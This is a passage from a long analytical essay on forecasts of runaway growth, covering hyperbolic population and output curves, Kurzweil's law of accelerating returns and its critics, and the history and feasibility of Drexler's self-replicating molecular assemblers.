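For more than thirty years, though, the formula's estimates had been too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, puts population ahead of the curve even in 1994. By 2000 it had fallen behind, at 6.1 billion people compared with the formula's 6.9 billion. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and then declined, whereas the formula required it to reach 3 percent by the mid-1990s.

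Population left the curve because parents had fewer children; hunger and crowding played little part. As countries grew richer, fewer infants died, more girls stayed in school, contraception spread, and family sizes fell. Better technology, which had once led to more people, now tended to lead to fewer births. Even without this change, population would soon have stopped following the curve. *1960*, an essay from the blog *Slate Star Codex*, points out that a population can at most double every generation, even under ideal conditions. By the late 1970s, the formula already required a doubling within about 25 years.

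The predicted date was also less certain than its margin of error suggested. *End of the world in 2026* lets readers adjust the curve themselves, and finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent, reaching infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well. When the data end well before the curve reaches infinity, curves with very different end dates can fit almost equally well.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the economic reasoning that the Illinois group had only sketched. A larger population produces more ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that people have children until their numbers reach the limit that technology allows. If each person adds the same percentage to technology, and population rises and falls with technology, then the growth rate of population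 is proportional to its size, which is p = 2 again. In the longer equation both λ and φ are 1, so a much smaller φ would still have produced runaway growth.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back to one million B.C. and found that it held through most of history. He also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the ice sheets melted and the seas rose. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of size. This comparison is better evidence than a curve through one series of numbers because it tests the proposed cause, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in crops, animals and climate.

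The long population series is rougher than a good fit suggests. On the Equitable Growth website, the economist Brad DeLong puts world population at about 50 million in 1000 B.C., 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 720 million in 1750. The oldest figures are informed guesses. If they are right, population grew by about 0.12 percent a year in the last millennium B.C. but by only 0.04 percent a year in the next, which began with more than three times as many people. The proportional rule describes the general direction over very long periods, but it can fail for a thousand years at a time.

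### Growth modes and the world economy

Hanson (1998, revised 2000) fitted a different curve to much the same history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He found that three periods of ordinary exponential growth, hunting, farming and industry, fit estimates of total world output over two million years well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. He joined the periods with a standard formula in which the output of one way of life can replace or complement that of another. On his estimates, farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming complemented each other, which made the industrial revolution the smoother transition.

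Within each period p is 1, so growth does not run away. The speed-ups happen at the transitions, much like Clemmensen's thresholds, and Hanson's curve does not explain what causes them. Hanson concluded that if there is another transition of the same kind, the economy might double in a matter of days, and that this might begin within a century. He said the record suggested this only "weakly", which is fair, since three periods contain just two transitions.

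His other estimates from those years varied with the method. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), his June 1998 announcement of an early version of the analysis to the Extropians, he put the next transition about 50 years away, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In an essay from the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson, 1998), he reasoned from the supply of investment instead and expected the change in about a century and a half. He argued that people's impatience ordinarily limits growth, because they will postpone spending only for a sufficient return. If a technology offered returns high enough to overcome that impatience, only the world's total wealth would limit investment, and growth would be much faster.

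Hyperbolic growth and growth by modes fit the distant past about equally well, but they predict different things for the present. A hyperbolic economy should keep speeding up as it gets larger, while an industrial one should grow steadily until a new mode begins. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years and the next about 600, followed by 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and then 15, ending in 1975. The trend then reversed. The next doubling took 20 years, ending in 1995, and the one after it was taking longer still.

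Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is the most careful test of the hyperbolic picture, using data on world output back to 10,000 B.C. Earlier writers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and judged the fit by eye. Roodman's model includes random shocks whose effects carry over from one period to the next, so it gives probabilities for many possible paths. When he started the model from 2019 output, an explosion to infinity was practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

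Roodman does not believe this forecast. The model has trouble accounting for the stable growth of recent decades, and it treats the economy as a single quantity, with no resources that can run out. When he added natural resources that growth can use up or replenish, the infinities disappeared, and some explosions turned into collapses. He concluded that the model's good fit to the past shows that the economy is unstable, but not that it is bound to grow. In a version posted in May 2026, he contrasts the result with the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

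The longer equation explains how growth could be explosive in the past and steady over the last century. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, gives the reasoning in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the growth models he finds most plausible, new ideas become harder to find, so steady growth in technology needs a steadily growing number of researchers. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if higher output also leads to more people. This feedback existed under Malthusian conditions but then ended, so it is no surprise that growth has not sped up since about 1880. It would return if output could buy machines that do the work of researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that the limits human biology sets on growth might not apply where machines can replace human labour.

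Growth sped up over thousands of years while technology increased the number of people who could improve it, and it stopped speeding up when technology no longer had that effect. This history makes a future runaway more believable than the twentieth century alone would suggest, but it doesn't show when one might happen or whether r will be above 1 for machine researchers. Kremer's result covers all human invention over many centuries, and r could be quite different for chips or software today.

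In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that runaway growth had already begun. The key issue in the paper is how easily computing can replace other inputs to production. If it replaces them easily, then as computing gets cheaper, firms will use so much more of it that its share of the economy rises and growth speeds up. If it replaces them poorly, cheap computing becomes a small part of total costs, and whatever remains scarce holds growth back.

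Nordhaus tested several predictions of the theory. Before a singularity, productivity should grow faster and faster, a rising share of income should go to owners of capital instead of workers, and information technology should make up a rising share of that capital. Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for productivity growth, which had not sped up. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that the economy would need many more decades to reach runaway growth. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end before the AI systems of the 2020s could have had much effect, so although the tests are good evidence about the computer age up to then, they are weak evidence about what came after.

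Such a change may also be slow to appear in economic statistics. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back. He called this "social shear". Hanson answered that the economy had long worked that way, with many more ideas than anyone could put into practice. If he was right, faster invention would raise output by a much smaller proportion, and runaway invention could be well under way before Nordhaus's tests detected it.

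### Kurzweil's law and its critics

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that technology itself accelerates, with the rate of progress doubling about every ten years. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling every decade gives closer to 15,000 years, but he also expected the acceleration to increase.

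In his account, each method improves exponentially until people exhaust its potential, and then a new method takes over. He counted five methods in computing, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 American census to the integrated circuit. He also plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

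Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions amount to p = 1, so he assumed exponential growth from the start. To get faster growth, he added the money and other resources that go into computing, which he assumed were already growing exponentially. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

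A double exponential is a runaway, since each doubling takes less time than the last. It never reaches infinity, because the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions has no limit. Kurzweil chose this form deliberately. He showed that any p above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, and he rejected that result because finite matter and energy can hardly hold infinite knowledge. In his basic derivation, however, all the extra speed comes from growing resources. Spending on computers can outgrow the economy only until computers take up most of it. After that, the extra speed can build up only as fast as the economy grows.

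His formula predicted that 1,000 dollars would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, which was his estimate of the power of a human brain, and that the doubling time would by then have fallen to eleven months. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2023 cost about 1,600 dollars and performed about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at ordinary precision, so 1,000 dollars bought about one two-hundredth of what he had predicted. The gap is much smaller at the low precision that neural networks can use, but the card still falls short. Computing kept getting cheaper quickly, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking.

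Kurzweil relied on milestones for the rest of technology and for evolution before it. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major steps of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had compiled such milestones himself but became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics in several articles from 2002 onwards. He objected that these lists depend on the compiler's judgement of what counts as a milestone.

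A list of major past events can seem to show acceleration even when there is none, because people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone picks one event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so events seem to come faster and faster as they approach the compiler's own lifetime. Someone who made such a list in 1500 would have seen the same pattern leading up to 1500. Combining many lists does not remove the bias if all the compilers live at about the same time.

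Modis also objected to treating the curve as exponential. Growth in a limited environment usually follows an S-curve, in which the relative growth rate falls as the level A nears a ceiling M: dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/M). When A is at a tenth of the ceiling, it grows only 10 percent more slowly than a true exponential would, too small a difference to detect in rough data. Modis found that an S-curve fitted his own milestones at least as well as an exponential did, and the S-curve implied that change was at about its fastest at the time he was writing.

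Kurzweil allowed for S-curves, since in his account each method reaches its limit and another replaces it. The two men disagree about whether there will always be another. Five methods in a row are some evidence that people find successors, but the whole series could still be the steep part of one larger S-curve. Neither man's data can settle this, because an exponential and an S-curve separate only near the ceiling, and nobody knows where that is.

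In *Singular Simplicity*, the Darmstadt philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubted that technology had accelerated at all. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers and antibiotics, and in those years child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of computing and the contraceptive pill. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 largely to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and did not accept it as a measure of technological progress.

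The comparison is a good reply to anyone who says acceleration is obvious, but it is another list of milestones and has the same weakness as Kurzweil's. One reader of Nordmann, who at first agreed with him, began listing changes since about 1957 and changed his mind as the list grew to include pacemakers, container shipping, medical scanners and satellite navigation. The fall in child mortality is stronger evidence because it is a measurement, though it could not have continued at that pace once few children were dying.

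Nordmann's other complaint was that people apply the growth curve of one technology to others. His main example was the link between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored the great concentration needed to send each bit. Their date was too early, but their forecast was more reasonable than he suggested. In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported brain implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of ordinary conversation.

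Nordmann's argument about Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, was stronger. The law held for so long partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. In the longer equation, L kept rising, so the curve shows what growing effort achieved and is not evidence that chips improved themselves. Nordmann added that the industry was worried about whether nanotechnology could keep the doublings going, while believers in the singularity assumed that it would.

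## Self-copying assemblers: how nanotechnology was to start the runaway, and what became of it

Chip makers used the word "nanotechnology" for finer ways of printing circuits. Eric Drexler, who popularized the word in the 1980s, used it for a different way of making things, and many Extropians expected the runaway to begin with it. *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, contrasts molecular technology with "bulk technology", which handles atoms in vast numbers at once. By that definition, flint-knapping and chip making are both bulk technology.

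### Drexler's proposal

A chemist who wants two molecules to join usually dissolves huge numbers of both and lets random motion bring them together. The molecules meet at every angle, so the chemist has to choose ones that react only in the right place. Drexler proposed positional assembly, in which a machine would hold one molecule still and bring the other to a chosen spot on it. The two would bond there through ordinary chemistry, because they could not touch anywhere else.

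Nobody has such a machine yet, so the proposal needs a way to build the first one. Drexler based his on living cells, where ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order given by a strand of RNA. In a 1981 paper he argued that engineers could learn to design new proteins that fold into machine parts. These parts would assemble themselves into crude machines that work in water and can place molecules precisely enough to build sturdier machines. After several rounds, engineers would have an assembler made of stiff, diamond-like material. Drexler still described a route of this kind in 2003, in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News* (introduced by Baum in *Nanotechnology*, 2003).

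*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's 1986 sketch of the finished device, a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in small groups of atoms, and a tape, much like a roll of punched paper, controls where the arm puts each group and when it changes the tool at its tip. The box and arm together contain about a million atoms, in as many as ten thousand moving parts. The arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so at the same speed it could swing back and forth fifty million times as often. Drexler assumed it would handle only a million atoms a second, close to the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules.

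An arm in a box cannot copy itself. It also needs a tape reader, equipment for processing raw chemicals, more arms to hold the work, and a simple computer, which Drexler put at 100 million atoms. The whole came to less than 150 million atoms, and he rounded it up to a billion to be safe. The time for one copy is then

1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or a little under 17 minutes. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If every machine builds one copy in each period, a single machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion.

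A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms, so the 69 billion machines would together weigh only 1.4 milligrams. Reaching a ton would take another eight hours of doubling, which agrees with Drexler's statement that they would weigh a ton in less than a day.

### What the sum assumes

This calculation assumes unlimited feedstock. Drexler imagined the first machine floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he knew the chemicals would run out. A ton of machines needs at least a ton of suitable molecules, pure enough that the wrong ones do not jam the machines, and someone has to make and deliver them. Growth can continue at the same pace only while the feedstock supply also doubles every 1,000 seconds.

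It also assumes that energy can get in and heat can get out. If placing each atom releases one electron volt of heat, which is typical for a chemical reaction, building a kilogram of machines would release about 8 million joules. That is enough to heat more than 20 kilograms of water from room temperature to boiling. A few milligrams of machines in a bottle would cause no trouble, but a ton of them copying itself every 1,000 seconds would give off 8 megawatts.

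The speed assumed for an assembler's arm comes from an enzyme that repeats one simple reaction. A ribosome is a closer comparison because it builds by following instructions. In bacteria, it adds only about 20 amino acids a second, or about 300 atoms. At that rate, one arm would need more than five weeks to place a billion atoms. A fast-growing bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes because it has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once.

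Errors matter most, because each copy takes a billion steps. The table shows the worst case, in which a single misplaced atom ruins a copy and nothing repairs it.

| Errors per atom placed | Copies that work | Working machines after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 69 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90 percent | 12 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 37 percent | 79,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 |

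A sensible design would tolerate many errors, as cells do, and check its parts before using them. But the table shows how sharply the result depends on a number that nobody could measure in 1986. Drexler claimed in 2003 that positional control could make chemical steps as reliable as the switching in a digital computer, citing his book *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, replaced the floating self-copying assembler with a factory. Small devices fixed in place join molecules into tiny blocks, and larger devices join those into bigger blocks, until the product is large enough to hold. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's illustration of this "convergent assembly", in which robots build a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on. Ten levels are enough to get from molecules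 to the car, because they allow for 10^30 pieces, which is more than the number of atoms in a car.

Drexler calculated that such factories could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. At that rate, one factory weighing about a kilogram would become about twelve in ten hours and a billion in three and a half days, after thirty doublings. The factories do not need free-roaming robots. They could also make computers that carry out 10^16 instructions a second on one watt. By Kurzweil's estimate, that is the raw computing power of a human brain, which explains why people who wanted superintelligence were so interested in assemblers.

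In both versions the doubling time is constant, so a runaway would still need better designs.

### The argument on the Extropians' list

In September 1996 the Extropians argued for more than a week over whether assemblers would start a singularity. Lyle Burkhead began the thread with *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (Burkhead, 1996), which attacked the idea that molecular manufacturing would make goods free. John Clark had given the water in a public fountain as an example of something already too cheap to charge for. Burkhead answered that the fountain is supplied by pipes, tanks and reservoirs, all of which cost money. Silk is expensive because silkworms need very particular conditions, and diamonds that grew on trees would still have a price because the trees would need particular conditions too.

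His main argument concerned the "genie machine", a phrase he took from *Engines of Creation* for a device that makes whatever its owner asks for. He claimed that only a large industrial economy can do that. The United States qualifies, and Japan just about does, but Taiwan and Norway are too small. Such a machine has "a hundred million jobs that need to be done", and shrinking the workers does not reduce that number. He asked readers to imagine Japan shrunk to the size of a beach ball. Its people could make almost anything on their own scale, but asking them for a full-sized ship would be like asking the real Japan for an object as big as the Earth.

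The beach ball is the weaker half of Burkhead's argument. A fixed population of tiny workers could never build a ship, but one that doubles every few hours could soon be large enough, and convergent assembly gives it a way to pass work up from one scale to the next. The point about complexity is stronger, though counting jobs exaggerates it. A country has far fewer different skills than jobs, since its hundreds of thousands of cooks, for example, all know much the same things. A machine that copies itself also has to make only one product. The bacterium *E. coli* copies itself from sugar and a few salts with about four thousand genes. Burkhead's argument therefore applies to the further step from a machine that makes itself to one that makes everything, because somebody has to work out how to make each new thing. It does not affect Drexler's replication calculation.

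Rich Artym, the thread's most enthusiastic defender of assemblers, thought Burkhead had overlooked how copying would affect factories. Today people buy from factories because making modern goods takes enormous equipment, even when the raw materials cost next to nothing. Self-copying assemblers would bring the price of that equipment close to zero. Once a usable system entered the public domain, as he was sure one would, the main reason for having factories would disappear.

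Sandberg replied that an assembler can build a copy of itself, but that building one for use in the bloodstream, or one based on silicon instead of carbon, "would require some work and expertise". He expected ways of creating new means of production to become more important than production itself soon after nanotechnology became useful. He noted that programmers keep writing new compilers even though the old ones can in principle do the same things. Artym's argument about the cost of adding machines leaves out the cost of developing better ones.

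Hanson had already told Clemmensen that invention and marketing cost money, just as production does. He also doubted that people would want to leave the economy once they could feed and house themselves, since hardly anyone chooses to live as a mountain man now, even though one could do so quite well by historical standards. If the population exploded, there might not be enough land and sunlight for everyone to live apart, and people who left might lose their property to better-armed neighbours. Clemmensen expected the existing economy to collapse before a new one could form. Hanson answered that this depended on the speed of the change, and asked why it should be so fast.

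In the comments under *Coming soon (or not)* (2008), a blog post by the physicist Richard Jones, a reader estimated the capital cost of manufacturing at about 5 percent of American output. Eliminating that cost would give the economy a one-time boost, which the reader compared to that of the internet in the late 1990s. Another reader objected that the estimate left out what people would do with the new abilities, such as making solar cells in enormous quantities. The objection is fair, because a new technology is seldom valuable only for what it saves on old products. But each new use would have to be designed, tested and installed, which would again incur Hanson's costs.

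Clemmensen had tried to answer Hanson with four propositions. Two were assumptions, that engineers can make the first assembler and that someone will write capable design software. From these he argued, in two steps, that people would have working factories and that the factories and the software together would lead to "rapid feedback, economic meltdown, and the Singularity".

The other two propositions rested on *Nanosystems*, and he had not felt able to judge its thermodynamics, which determines how much heat the machines give off and how often random motion puts a molecule in the wrong place. He had checked what he could of the argument, but the replication calculation depended on the parts he could not check.

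McCluskey had expected long trial and error, and Clemmensen had answered that each assembler would help build the next. Artym argued that assemblers would also speed up the testing, because researchers could spot an unstable arrangement of atoms almost at once and early systems could run through "zillions" of arrangements. He also rejected McCluskey's comparison of the first assemblers with the first computer, which nobody expected to run an advanced programming language. He said the first assemblers would be simple arms controlled by ordinary outside computers, and so fully programmable from the start.

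Suppose assemblers are searching for a structure with 20 positions and ten possible choices for each, which makes 10^20 arrangements. One assembler testing a million arrangements a second would need about three million years to try them all. A billion assemblers would finish in little more than a day, so copying turns some hopeless searches into easy ones. But with 30 positions, the same billion assemblers would need about 30 million years, so engineers would have to know roughly where to look. Someone would also have to build an instrument that detects whether each trial has worked.

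*Unbounding the Future*, a popular 1991 book by Drexler and two colleagues, made a more careful case that progress would be fast. Its chapter on the subject, Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, compares spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take decades, with software, where it takes minutes or hours. Personal computer programs went through several generations while the Space Shuttle kept one basic design. The chapter argues that early work with molecular manipulators should also be reasonably fast, because single chemical steps are quick. It is plausible that the steps would be quick, but less certain that people could learn from them quickly. Drug chemists also work with quick reactions, and they still take years to develop a new medicine.

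Damien Sullivan was one of the few others in the thread to express doubt. He admitted he had no strong argument, only a worry that the engineering might be much harder than people expected.

### Programmed or paid

Burkhead sharpened his argument in April 1999. He now thought atoms were irrelevant, and that Drexler's prospect was dizzying because it assumed machines would design and organize everything for free. He asked readers to imagine ordering the head of Exxon to lay a pipeline from their back yard to Saudi Arabia. The head of Exxon would obviously refuse, and Burkhead saw no reason why an Exxon staffed by mite-sized robots with the same abilities would be more obliging. He argued that robots unable to make decisions would need people to program them, which is work, while robots that could make decisions would be workers themselves and want to be paid.

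Dan Fabulich had a good answer to the first half. Programming assemblers to build a battleship might be as hard as writing a large operating system from scratch, but people would have to do it only once. Building a second battleship would then be as easy as installing a copy. Robert Bradbury agreed that complex products would be expensive to design and thought manufacturers would spread the cost over long production runs. One of his examples was a brick that reads the plan and stacks itself, which would be expensive to design but cheap once builders had used it in millions of houses. He also pointed out that only nanotechnology and biotechnology can build their own factories, while chip making depends on other industries, such as machining and crystal growing.

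Spreading the cost over many copies makes existing products cheap, but it does less for a runaway, which needs a stream of new designs, each with the cost of its own first copy. The second half of Burkhead's dilemma, that any designer good enough to do the work will demand wages, is an assumption about what minds want, though he called it a logical point. Natural selection shaped what people want, and a capable machine need not want the same things. Present AI systems write programs without asking for a share of the proceeds, although their owners charge for the computing. Much more capable systems might not be so willing, and Burkhead was right that *Engines of Creation* depended on whether they would be. Without cheap and capable designers, molecular manufacturing is, in his words, "just agribusiness", and the assembler is far less powerful.

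### Whether assemblers are possible

All of this assumed that someone could build an assembler, and outsiders were slow to examine that assumption. When Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) debated it in *Whole Earth Review*, Kevin Kelly complained in his introduction that the public discussion had so far contained no technical criticism.

The first prominent attack was *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), published in the April 1996 issue of *Scientific American*. Stix contrasted believers who expected the manipulation of single atoms to bring global abundance with researchers who worked at that scale and doubted it. He closed by comparing the field to what the physicist Richard Feynman had called cargo cult science, which has the outward forms of science but none of the substance. His most technical material came from the chemist David Jones, who had asked in *Nature* where assemblers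 would get their energy and how they would identify and locate each atom.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, published a full rebuttal by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and collected protests from readers. Feynman's son Carl, who had discussed nanotechnology at length with his father, wrote in a letter included in the institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* that his father saw no physical law against it. He also argued that analysing machines before anyone builds them is no more a cargo cult than astronautics was before Sputnik. The magazine's editors replied that the rebuttal pointed out few specific errors. Drexler had the stronger case on David Jones's questions, because atoms never move freely in Drexler's design. Conveyors and arms hold every part from start to finish, so the controlling computer can track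 where each one is.

Much of the evidence on Drexler's side consisted of simulations. In 1997 *Scientific American*'s website praised work at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Al Globus and colleagues had simulated gears made from carbon nanotubes and found that they would turn. Such a simulation shows that a part would hold together and work once it existed, but not how to make it. In one of the 1996 letters, an engineer at Silicon Graphics called making the parts "a challenging bootstrapping problem" and thought that modest funding and a few clever people would solve it, but no one has done so in the thirty years since.

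Smalley objected on chemical grounds. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, and he was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), another *Scientific American* article, he asked when Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". He argued that when an arm puts an atom in place, the neighbouring atoms respond, because each bond depends on all the atoms around it. The machine would therefore have to control every nearby atom, with one arm for each. But the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and arms made of atoms are too thick to fit into it together. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which the moving atom would bond to the arm and could not be released.

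Finney posted excerpts to the Extropians and said that people who already knew Smalley's views would find little new in them. Drexler and several colleagues published a reply that year, and in 2003 Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter saying he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. In his proposal, an arm would carry a reactive molecule, whose own bonds keep its atoms in place, much as an enzyme brings two molecules together without holding each atom.

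Experiments support Drexler on this narrow point. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a molecule of carbon monoxide, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two. In 2003, a group at Osaka used the tip of a force microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. Both groups worked in a vacuum at very low temperatures. A single tip was enough for these reactions despite being thick and sticky, so Smalley's argument cannot be a general proof.

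Smalley then changed his argument. He wrote that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and so cannot make silicon, steel or most of the materials of modern industry. If they work without water, they need a kind of chemistry that nobody has. He overstated the case in saying that enzymes work only in water, because Alexander Klibanov's laboratory at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some work in nearly dry organic solvents. But it was reasonable for him to ask what chemistry assemblers would use without water.

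Drexler answered that the factories would use machines, not enzymes or living cells, to bring molecules together in a vacuum, repeatedly and at a chosen angle. The machines would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. If one set of conditions gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley replied in his last letter that pushing two molecules together gives a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably would make up more than "a very, very short list".

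Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how long that list of reactions is, and neither could settle it by argument. If it is long, engineers can choose enough reactions to build a complete factory, whereas with a short list they might make a few materials atom by atom but never a machine that makes another. Each man also inferred too much from the other's silence. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work. Drexler said his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny. The New Atlantis (2004) similarly judged that no one had sustained a scientific case against it, though an analysis can also go unrefuted because few people are able to test it.

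The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) included an official assessment requested by the US Congress. The committee accepted that people can make theoretical calculations about such systems, but found that nobody could reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It also could not identify the best line of research, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

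The speed, errors and energy use on the committee's list are also the main inputs to Drexler's replication calculation. The committee therefore concluded that the calculation might be right but that nobody could yet know. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute called this "quite good" compared with earlier reports from Washington and welcomed the call for experiments.

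Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, accepted that small machines are possible but doubted that they would look like Drexler's. His article on nanotechnology appeared in a 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* devoted to the singularity, and he defended it in the comments on his blog. In water at room temperature, molecules constantly jostle anything a few nanometres long, and surfaces stick together. The molecular machines in cells work in these conditions because they are flexible and make use of the jostling. Jones thought rigid gears and rods were the wrong design for these conditions, and he expected medical devices to develop gradually from existing drug-delivery methods. He thought machines that worked only in the cold and in a vacuum would have almost no economic importance.

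Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, pointed out in the comments that the factory could sit in a sealed chamber and make sturdier devices for use in the body. If it could make solar cells and more factories with almost no labour, it would repay the cost of vacuum pumps and cooling. Jones answered that liquid nitrogen only halves the size of the atoms' vibrations, and that industrial processes which need liquid helium or an extreme vacuum are painful and expensive. His objection is strong against robots in the bloodstream, but for a sealed factory it is an estimate of costs, and chip makers already run many of their processes in vacuum chambers.

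### What exists now

Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler, or any machine that places molecules one after another to build a copy of itself. Researchers have achieved parts of the proposal separately.

Scanning-probe microscopes come closest to positional assembly. In 2016, a group at Delft stored a kilobyte of data by moving individual chlorine atoms on a copper surface. Writing each block of 64 bits took minutes, so the microscope was at least a million times slower than Drexler's arm. In 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit processor built around phosphorus atoms that its engineers had placed in silicon with such a microscope. Both devices are patterns on or just beneath a surface. Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham received British public money from 2008 to try some of Freitas and Merkle's proposed reactions for building with diamond.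 The group flipped pairs of silicon atoms by force alone, but the diamond machinery still exists only as a design.

Zyvex Labs, a Texas company that sells equipment for removing single hydrogen atoms from silicon, argues that getting assemblers to work together would take at least as much development as building a perfect arm. Useful products contain so many atoms that billions of assemblers would have to build them in parallel.

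DNA has gone further with copying. In 2006, Paul Rothemund at Caltech showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape, a method he called DNA origami. In 2017, a group at New York University reported small DNA rafts that copy a pattern. The number of copies grew about 1.93 times with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, close to the doubling in Drexler's sum, and 24 cycles produced more than seven million. But the experimenters had to supply ready-made rafts for the copies, because the rafts could only arrange finished parts, not make them.

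Protein design, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 route, has advanced most. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2022 his laboratory reported protein axles that fit into protein rings, and in 2025 it reported designed enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. Smalley had insisted that an assembler would need a tool very much like an enzyme, and chemists can now design some simple enzymes to order. They still need living cells, or cell extracts, to make the proteins. David Leigh's group in Manchester has made a molecule with a swinging arm that carries its cargo between two reactive sites and can make any of four products on command. It works in solution, and chemists add the ingredients for each step.

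| | Places parts where a program directs | What it can make | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning-probe microscope | yes, slowly | patterns on a few kinds of surface | no |
| DNA origami | no, the parts find their own places | DNA shapes and things attached to them | only from ready-made parts |
| Designed proteins | no, they fold by themselves | proteins and the products of their reactions | no |
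| Bacterium | partly, through its ribosomes | biological materials | yes, in about 20 minutes |
| Drexler's factory (proposed) | yes, a million times a second | a very wide range | yes, in under three hours |

Bacteria prove that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly from simple chemicals, but no one has proved that a machine can combine this with programmed placement and a wide range of materials. *Nanotechnology's spring*, an essay from about 2022 in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that the history of precision gives no reason to think engineers will stop short of single atoms. They began with crude tools and now have a gravitational-wave detector whose precision corresponds to measuring the distance to a nearby star to within a hair's width. This history is a good reason to expect finer tools, but it relied on engineers using each generation of tools to make the next, which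 they mostly cannot do at the molecular scale.

Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*, a reply to another post by Jones, explains the difficulty. An engineer can bolt a new motor of ordinary size into a machine the same day, but a chemist who makes a molecular motor has nothing to bolt it to, because brackets, bearings and wires that small do not exist. The institute therefore favours Feynman's idea of using ordinary machines to build smaller machines, which build still smaller ones, so that engineers always have a full set of tools.

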